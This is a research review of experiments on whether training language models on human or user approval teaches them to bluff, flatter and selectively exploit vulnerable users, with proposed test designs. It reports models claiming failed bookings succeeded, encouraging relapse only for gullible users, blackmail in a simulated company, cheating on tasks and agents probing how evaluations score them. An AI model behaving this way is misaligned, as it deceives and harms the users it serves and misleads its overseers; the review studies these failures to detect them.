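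The argument about limited time has some merit, since a person reading 250 words a minute could read only about a fifth of the average passage in three minutes. But that person could still search for the relevant part or check a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. In the earlier research that the team cites as a precedent, the judges lacked the passage but had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The corrected experiment has the opposite weakness, since its reward model could read the whole passage, which is more than real raters could read in the time allowed.

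The reply is less convincing about the policy. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding the document from the model that has to answer questions about it. Models do often face questions they can't answer, and it matters whether training then teaches them to bluff. But in this experiment the model faced such questions nearly nine times in ten, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard pipeline, and *The Policy Cliff* cites the study as evidence about standard RLHF.

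Even so, evaluators who had the full passage accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the run trained on correctness suggests that the reward was an important cause. The passage experiments are therefore good evidence that rewarding plausible arguments teaches a model to persuade when neither it nor its judge can check the facts. They are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because there the model can usually read what it is asked about.

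The programming result seems more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward imitated a shortcut that the evaluators used. It is also narrower, since the reward came from a rule the researchers wrote. The experiment shows what happens when training rewards passing easy tests, not what a reward model learns from people's preferences.

Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead is when the feedback comes from paid annotators. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates that incentive.

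### Later experiments

No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the passages restored. The closest work gives the model the facts and hides them only from the person rating it, whereas the original experiment hid them from both.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features when the customer couldn't. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they wanted. An AI model played the customers who gave these ratings.

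The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the assistants and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
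| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally at first, although customers of the one trained on immediate ratings would on average have been better off buying nothing. The first rating therefore failed to measure what the customers cared about. But the human study didn't include the assistant from before training, so it can't show how much training on immediate ratings changed the assistant.

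Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made that comparison, though without human evaluators. They asked a Llama 3 assistant about the cheapest product before and after the assistant was trained on immediate ratings. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Estimates of the assistant's internal beliefs suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts faithfully but had not become much more confused about them.

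These experiments answer part of the criticism by Chandna and colleagues, because false claims became common even when the assistant had the information it needed to be honest, though they were most common when the facts were missing. However, the simulated customers rated only their satisfaction and could check only the price. A paid annotator with a search engine would have caught some of the false claims.

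In the more recent study by Naveed and Fain, people rated assistants that had different instructions but the same training. The study therefore shows what people approve of, but it doesn't test what training on their approval would produce.

Training can also improve people's judgement if the reward depends on it. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to improve the decisions people made after reading its explanations, in a task where they had to tell AI-written texts from human ones. People's estimated accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 55.1% with the best alternative. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing to a much smaller model trained to spot errors. Contractors found these solutions as easy to judge as the original model's. More of the solutions were correct than the original model's,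 but fewer than when the training rewarded correctness alone.

### A sounder test

A test that avoided these problems would have the following features:

- The policy gets the documents it would have in normal use, and people confirm on a sample of questions that the documents contain the answers. A separate set of unanswerable questions tests for bluffing.
- The reward model learns from choices made by real raters, with their usual time limits and sources. The researchers report exactly what the raters, the reward model and the policy could each see.
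- The researchers train one version on approval and another on correctness, from the same starting model, and repeat each run several times.
- New evaluators judge answers from all the versions without knowing which is which, and nobody sees the same question twice. Some have the raters' usual time limit, and others have as long as they want. If only the hurried group accepts more wrong answers after training, the model has learned to exploit haste.
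- For each version, the researchers report accuracy, approval, and the shares of right and wrong answers that evaluators accept. They calculate the false positive rate on questions that all the versions got wrong.
- Each group of evaluators judges at least 400 wrong answers from each version. That is roughly enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%, and the researchers would need more if a few people made most of the judgements.
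- The researchers conclude that training on approval taught the model to mislead only if approval rises by more than the gain in accuracy explains, and the false positive rate rises more than it does in the version trained on correctness.

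## Testing whether a model responds to a person's emotion or doubt

The experiment by Wen and colleagues tested only for average exploitation. To detect targeted exploitation, a tester must show that the model contains information about the person, that this information changes the answer, and that training on approval caused the model to use it that way.

Probes can test whether a model's activations contain information about a person's emotion or doubt. Changing the signs of emotion or doubt in a question, or changing the activations directly, shows whether the model uses that information. Repeating the comparison on versions of the model from before and after training shows whether the behaviour came from training.

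### Probes for users' characteristics

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for information about users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of Llama 2 Chat, an open chatbot. They had no real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write 13,900 synthetic ones, each meant to reflect a characteristic assigned to the user. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. On conversations held out of training, the probes classified users correctly 94–98% of the time.

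An October 2026 reanalysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), showed that this proves little. Garg trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of short text fragments and none of the chatbot's activations. The classifier was right 92–98% of the time, and all the original probes' scores fell within its margin of error.

Suppose a role-played wealthy user mentions her yacht. The chatbot may have inferred that she is rich, or its activations may simply still carry the word "yacht". A probe would score well in both cases. Garg therefore measures how much of the available room for improvement a probe uses:

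share recovered = (probe's accuracy − text classifier's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − text classifier's accuracy)

If the text classifier is right 96% of the time, the probe 97%, and the best possible accuracy is 100%, the probe achieves a quarter of the possible improvement over the classifier. But with 600 test conversations, the standard error of the probe's accuracy is about 0.7 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. The conversations revealed the answers so plainly that the test could hardly have detected an inference even if the model had made one. Garg therefore concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

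The probes generally became more accurate in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they weren't just picking up the raw text. That argument is weak because the probes read the activations at a single point after the conversation, and the model needs several layers to bring information there from earlier words. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the probes were only picking up words from the text.

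A better test trains the probe on one kind of wording and tries it on another. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations by one model and tested it on conversations by another, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, which would leave a probe more room to outperform it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had already made the training and test wording differ more. They trained probes only on users' introductions, only some of which stated a characteristic. Then scripted users asked three open models for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and other topics with stereotyped associations.

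The probes had not seen these topics in training, but their predictions still moved towards the stereotyped group, especially for gender and race, sometimes even after the user had stated a different identity. In one example, a man asks about clothing design and the model treats him as a woman. These shifts are harder to explain by wording, although a model's activations might associate "beer" with "man" without representing anything about this user. Some models also avoided naming a user's characteristics when asked, even though the probes could read them, so asking a model what it has inferred is a poor test.

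Unlike age and gender, a rater's mood can change within an hour. A probe for distress has the same problem as the probes for age and gender, because people in distress often say they are distressed.

### Representations of emotion

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories depicting each emotion, then used the stories to find a corresponding direction in its activations. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) attributes these directions to pretraining on human writing, not to safety training. The same direction is active whether the model is processing a fictional character's situation, a user's or its own. It tracks the emotion relevant at that point in the text, not a lasting mood.

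The representations therefore cover users' emotions, but a strong signal for sadness doesn't show whose sadness it is. The signal might come from a grieving user or from a cheerful one who wants a summary of a tragic novel.

Changing these directions also changed the model's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes an experiment in a simulated company in which Claude sometimes used blackmail. Strengthening the direction for "desperate" while suppressing the one for "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero. The representations also predicted sycophancy. But the researchers altered the activations directly in the blackmail experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that a user's distress would change an answer.

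The main published objections concern what the directions represent. Goldenberg and Gross reject Anthropic's term "functional emotions" because fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no comparable reorganization in Claude, only learned concepts of emotion. This objection matters much less for this report than for whether Claude has emotions, because a model could exploit someone's sadness with only a concept of sadness.

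Peiris argues that the directions found by Sofroniew and colleagues may track situations that people happen to describe in emotional language. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made Claude cheat more on tasks, but its writing showed no desperation. Weakening the "calm" direction also made it cheat more, and its writing became visibly agitated. Peiris takes this mismatch as a sign that something other than emotion drove the cheating. The evidence is suggestive at best, since people can also be desperate without showing it. However, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings may partly confound their directions.

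A direction labelled "sad" may respond to the fact that a user has lost her job, whatever she feels about it. A tester can check this with messages from four people: one devastated by losing a job, one relieved to lose a job, one delighted by a promotion, and one dreading a promotion. The direction should respond similarly to the devastated and dreading users if it tracks feeling, and to the two who lost jobs if it tracks the situation.

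The messages should also avoid naming the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) points out that studies reporting "emotion circuits" used texts containing explicit emotion words, so the circuits might have detected the word "devastated" and not its meaning. Keeman also reports that language models detect emotion and identify which emotion it is through separable processes. A model might therefore detect that a user is upset without distinguishing fear from grief.

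### From information to a changed answer

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found affected the chatbot's answers. For each characteristic, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the activations towards one group or the other, and GPT-4 tried to tell which answer belonged to which group. It was right on 80–93% of the questions when the directions came from the original probes. Directions from a second set of probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's own message, raised this to 93–100%, even though these probes were slightly less accurate at reading the characteristics. The direction that best predicts a characteristic therefore isn't necessarily the one that most influences the answer.

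Some changes went beyond tailoring. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

This kind of test shows that a representation can influence answers, but changing the representation by a large amount may produce activations that no real conversation would. Changing what the user writes avoids this problem.

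In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained the models to imitate them. Then they compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling, suggested a wrong answer, or did both. In the paper's illustration, a user who has been feeling low says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

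| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models' error rates by about 4.5 points, from 7.4 when the user expressed no feelings to 11.9. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so the warm models weren't reacting to emotional language in general. When the user stated a false belief, adding an emotion widened the gap by only about a point, which suggests that the false belief caused most of the extra errors.

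Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, depending on the model and the test, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the extra errors. The warm models hadn't generally become less capable, either. With one exception, they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

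This is good evidence that a user's sadness can make a model less accurate. It isn't evidence that the model learned to exploit sadness for approval, because the training involved no ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) note that the problem arose without any preference optimization. They also found a similar but weaker and less consistent effect when they only instructed two models to be warm. Their explanation is that in human writing, warmth often goes together with not contradicting people, so a model that learns one may pick up the other.

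### Learners who sound unsure

A model might defer to someone who sounds certain, or it might reassure someone who sounds hesitant by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested this with simulated students. A student states a misconception, the AI tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The student sounds tentative, neutral or assertive. They push back by citing notes or a teacher, using advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson, or asking the tutor not to tell them they are wrong.

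The table shows how often each tutor's second reply endorsed or blurred the misconception, with about 252 dialogues for each figure.

| Tutor | Form of pressure | Tentative | Neutral | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Authority | 17.1% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Jargon | 9.1% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Emotional appeal | 18.3% | 19.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Authority | 16.0% | 14.7% | 15.1% |
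| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jargon | 27.0% | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotional appeal | 9.9% | 7.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.2 barely responded to the student's confidence. Its largest difference, between 9.1% and 6.0%, could easily be due to chance. Claude also responded little in most cases, but when pressured with jargon, it gave in to tentative students about twice as often as to the others. That gap is about four times its standard error, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if models simply deferred to confident people.

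The reason is unclear. Confidence made almost no difference when students made an emotional appeal, which makes it less likely that Claude was reassuring hesitant students. A particular phrase might have caused the pattern, because the benchmark drew the students' words from fixed lists that depended partly on their level of confidence. The study also doesn't show how much the emotional appeal itself mattered, because it didn't test students who pushed back without any of the three kinds of pressure.

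The figures also depend on who judged the replies. GPT-5.2 and Claude each judged all of them, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies. The researchers reviewed the 530 replies on which the two models disagreed and judged 520 sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If that rate holds for the other replies both models passed, the overall failure rate is closer to 23% than to the reported 14%. A reply that politely corrects a user can look much like one that politely gives in, which is a problem for any test of how models treat emotional users.

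### When the model is unsure

A model may also give in because it is unsure of its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this in seven models with medical, business and economics questions. They asked each ten-option question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts in which the model chose answer a. H is zero if the model always chooses the same answer and one bit if it splits its choices evenly between two answers. The researchers then gave the model a shorter version of the question, suggested a new wrong answer, and asked whether it wanted to switch.

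On economics questions, the models switched an average of 10.1% of the time when their earlier answers had all agreed, and 37.6% when they had varied. On medical diagnosis the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%. Llama 3.3 showed the largest difference, with 7.0% and 77.2% in economics.

Real conversations could easily give a false sign of emotional exploitation if distressed people ask harder questions. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of the questions it is sure about and 40% of the others, whatever the user's mood. If distressed people ask about something the model is unsure of 60% of the time, and calm people do so 20% of the time, the model will give in to distressed people 28% of the time and to calm people 16% of the time. A developer who compared these rates might wrongly conclude that the model was exploiting distress.

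The studies of warmth and tutoring avoid this error because they ask the same questions in every tone. But the tone could still change the model's confidence. Warmth training might also have made the models less confident in the right answers, and so easier to sway. A tester can check by measuring the entropy separately for each tone and comparing cases where it is equal.

Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the suggestion. Models generally switched more often when the user stated a belief than when they merely mentioned another option, and more often still when the suggestion came from a senior expert. So the models responded to apparent expertise as well as to their own uncertainty. Deferring to apparent expertise can be sensible, since an attending physician usually knows more than a layperson.

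Guo and colleagues treat switching at zero entropy as pure sycophancy and attribute it to alignment training, but neither conclusion is secure. Slocum and colleagues showed that preference training itself makes a model's answers less varied, so a model that gives the same answer 100 times may be less certain than it looks. All seven models had also already been through instruction training, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that isolating its effect would require comparing them with their base versions.

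### Whether reward training taught the behaviour

None of these experiments shows that training on approval made a model respond to emotion or doubt. The emotion directions came from pretraining, and the warm models learned from imitation. Williams and colleagues showed that training on users' feedback can teach a model to single out susceptible people, but both the users and their feedback were simulated. In August 2026 the evaluator METR found that AI agents had tried to learn how an evaluation scored them, but that scoring was automated and did not involve human feelings.

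The most direct test puts the same questions, in the same range of tones, to a model from before reward training and to the version that came out of it. The questions should have known answers, and the user should suggest a wrong one. In one version the user is neutral, and in others sad, anxious, angry or full of self-doubt. Another version adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length, perhaps about the weather, to show whether any extra text causes errors. The tester then looks at how much each tone changes the error rate, and whether that change grew during training. With invented figures:

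| Version of the model | Errors, neutral user | Errors, sad user | Effect of sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| After reward training | 15% | 27% | +12 points |

Training has made this model more accurate for neutral users and less accurate for sad ones, so the effect of sadness has grown by 8 points. With about 800 questions in each tone, a tester would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. Fewer questions may be enough because the model answers the same ones before and after training. If the effect had already been 12 points before this training, earlier training would be the cause.

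Outside researchers can run this comparison on open models such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers release versions from successive stages of training. But the result would reveal little about human raters, because much of the preference data for these models came from AI models rather than people. A company that trains on its users' ratings is much better placed to run the test, because it has both the ratings and the earlier versions of the model.

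The company would also need a third version, trained from the same starting point but rewarded for correctness. If sadness has the same effect on that version, training on approval isn't the cause. If sadness affects only the version trained on approval, the company still has to find out whether the change makes sad users more likely to approve. It could show them the inaccurate answer and an equally kind, accurate one, and see which they prefer.

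## Training on user feedback without rewarding manipulation

Companies that train on their users' ratings are best placed to run these tests and have the most need to. Users' ratings are riskier than annotators' labels because the person rating the answer has usually written the prompt too. This combination is probably the source of sycophancy, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI.

Users also rate under worse conditions than annotators do. Nobody trains them or checks their work, and they usually rate an answer before finding out whether it was any good. Few users rate at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages received a heart, or "Love" reaction. A small, self-selected group can therefore have a large influence on the reward.

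### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues wanted to know what a model could learn from such ratings. Repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so they simulated the users. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write roughly 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
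|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels an urge to drink, gamble, steal or use drugs | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
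| Politics | A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, played the assistant and most of the simulated users. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies in the advice setting. The simulated users scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. Then they collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

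The assistant had been through safety training and at first behaved well in most respects, though it was already rather sycophantic about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Some of the harmful behaviour carried over to new settings. A model trained only on the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

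### Singling out 2% of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user's ratings rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, since no user could see the tool fail, but not for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore created two kinds of therapy user and gave the assistant notes on each person, as if from earlier sessions. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The notes described the other users as independent, and they did not reward such encouragement.

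Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, from a model trained with 10% susceptible users, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take some to get through his shifts. The model tells him to take a small hit when the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance. When they instead describe him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family, the model warns him against relapsing and offers to help him find other ways to cope.

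So few people may have had such an effect partly because training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations. If every susceptible user's conversation reached the top sixteenth, 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples. Real feedback could concentrate influence in the same way if the people most pleased by flattery are also the most likely to give feedback.

The model also needs a cue that separates susceptible users from others well. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's score by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. Encouragement then raises the average score only if the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. If half of all users are susceptible, a cue reaches that threshold when it is 1.25 times as common among them as among other users, but if only 2% are susceptible, it has to be about 61 times as common.

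### Checking the cues

A note calling someone gullible is such a strong hint that the researchers worried it had made the task too easy. They tried four alternatives, each with a population split evenly between the two kinds of user:

- They removed the notes but left fairly clear hints in the user's message. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
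- They made the hints subtle. The model struggled to tell the users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- They gave both kinds of user identical opening situations, so that only the later conversation could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.
- They made favourite colour the only difference, with red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned this arbitrary rule faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullible people.

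These results show that the model doesn't need to be told who is gullible and can use any trait that happens to predict approval, but not that it could find 2% of users from subtle hints. With the accuracy it had in the third experiment, a model facing a 2% minority would give harmful encouragement to about 13 ordinary users for every susceptible one, and the ordinary users' low ratings would discourage the behaviour. The researchers expect the proportions to change with the share of susceptible users, but they didn't report results for the alternative cues at 2%.

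Williams and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the simulation are also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting who chose the harmful action then had a good experience. Gullible users simulated by a language model may be more alike than any real group of people, and so easier to exploit. The researchers trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. The models were small even for 2024, and a more capable one might either infer users' traits more accurately or keep more of its safety training.

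The researchers argue that they only needed to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not how often it does. That is fair, and the experiment remains the most direct demonstration that training on approval can produce targeted exploitation. But a company can't use it to estimate how many of its real users would reward such treatment.

### Why the remedies disappointed

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round, using two public datasets of harmless and harmful answers. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The safety examples didn't include the situations in which harmful answers earned high ratings, so the model could presumably fit both the safety data and the user feedback by behaving harmfully only with susceptible users.

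The second approach was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and combining the better ones didn't improve results further.

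Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed many of the harmful conversations. This surprised the researchers, because the judge was shown that the booking had failed and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

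In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But users still gave low ratings when they heard about an error, so the model learned to steer them away from booking, for instance by asking whether they were sure about travelling in such weather. A traveller would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but someone who was talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool failed.

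### Why average scores missed the problem

The researchers also tested their models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Models trained on susceptible users alone often scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference in scores. Adding safety data sometimes made the scores better than the original model's, although the therapy model was still harmful.

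The benchmarks contained quiz questions, requests for feedback and unfinished sentences, with nothing to suggest that the writer was the kind of user the model had learned to exploit. Even with realistic conversations, reporting only an average could hide the problem. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 1% of conversations before training. After training, the rate is still 1% with 98% of users but 50% with the other 2%. The overall rate rises only to about 2%. Comparing 1,000 random conversations from each version would miss that change more often than not, while comparing 50 conversations with susceptible users from each version would make it obvious.

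### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case involving real users is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

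Automated evaluations before release looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly assigned users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of those evaluations tested for sycophancy, and user ratings were unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and several were concerned about its tone and style. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

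OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, OpenAI reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of either.

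This looks like average exploitation in a released product, though OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison with and without the new reward. It doesn't establish targeting, because a model that agrees with everybody will go along with an angry person's anger and an anxious person's fears even if it hasn't learned that such people are easier to please. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, which would fit targeting, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

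### Experiments on Meta's users

The experiment by Han and colleagues better isolates the effect of user feedback. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether this prediction had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

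Users gave hearts 9.7% more often with the lower weight and 28% more often with the higher one. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Because people often gave a heart as they said goodbye, weighting this reward too heavily also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, with the largest loss of helpfulness at the higher weight, although the paper's summary describes both as maintained. Those scores came from reward models, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements of quality would be. Still, approval from real users rose while the available measures of quality fell, which is what we would expect from average exploitation. The comparison didn't examine whether the model treated some users differently from others.

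Meta's later work is more cautious. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and approved of the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Approval rates varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict approval from the activity without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

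In the twelfth version, the company's reward model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but users' engagement fell. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning of overfitting. They use the two predictions only to help rank candidate replies, then train the model to imitate the best ones. For the reward, they rely mainly on trained annotators. This should reduce the pressure to exploit individual users' clicks. But the goal is still to increase engagement, and checking for falling engagement wouldn't catch a model that keeps lonely people talking by telling them what they want to hear.

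### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude. They used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the model's, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general.

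Where there was evidence of harm, people who regretted acting on Claude's words, such as by sending a message it had drafted, gave lower ratings than average. This isn't surprising, since the classifier identified them partly by their expressions of regret. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, and most of them expressed no regret.

These are correlations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common, although the raw ratings had suggested that users preferred it. The researchers suggest investigating training methods based on users' long-term outcomes instead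 of their immediate satisfaction.

### A procedure for developers

To find out what user feedback teaches a model, a developer should train two versions from the same starting point, one with the user-feedback reward and one without. The developer can then test both for targeted behaviour. OpenAI's account does not compare two such versions.

Testing should cover subgroups separately, with enough conversations in each to detect a problem that an average would hide. The obvious groups are people who express distress, loneliness, money trouble or heavy reliance on the assistant. Some test users should have stored memories. Some conversations should run for several turns, because the model in the simulations sometimes needed a second message to recognize a susceptible user.

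Comparing users who differ in only one trait then shows whether that trait causes the difference. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), customers asked shop and service assistants for advice in messages that differed by a single sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal. They then secretly instructed it to promote the other option and counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to take it. Having the first recommendation as a baseline is useful because advice may have no answer key.

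Among nine open models, the instruction increased such replies by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. Customers who admitted to knowing little received fewer such replies than knowledgeable ones. Jiang and colleagues studied the effect of a business's instructions, not of training on feedback. But a developer can use the same calculation with the two trained versions:

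targeting = (rate with feedback reward − rate without it, vulnerable users) − (rate with feedback reward − rate without it, matched users)

A positive result means the feedback reward increased the behaviour more for vulnerable users. Human reviewers should check a sample of the labels, because the two AI judges in the study agreed only moderately on which replies exploited a customer's situation (0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

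These tests can find only the traits that the developer thought to vary, and nobody would have thought to vary favourite colour. Developers should also read the conversations that earned the highest reward, especially those whose scores rose most during training, and look for what the users have in common. Outside testers can't easily do this because they don't have the training conversations. When a pattern appears, the developer can change the suspected trait in those conversations, generate new replies, and see whether the behaviour disappears. An AI judge can help find blatant cases, but people need to look for omissions and gentle discouragement, which the judges in the simulations often missed.

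Finally, the developer should measure what happened to users afterwards. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, but people still rated them helpful. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, ratings that customers gave after learning the outcome revealed a poor assistant that immediate ratings had missed. The developer could randomly assign users to the two versions, then ask them a week later whether the booking existed, whether the advice had worked, or whether they regretted a message they had sent.

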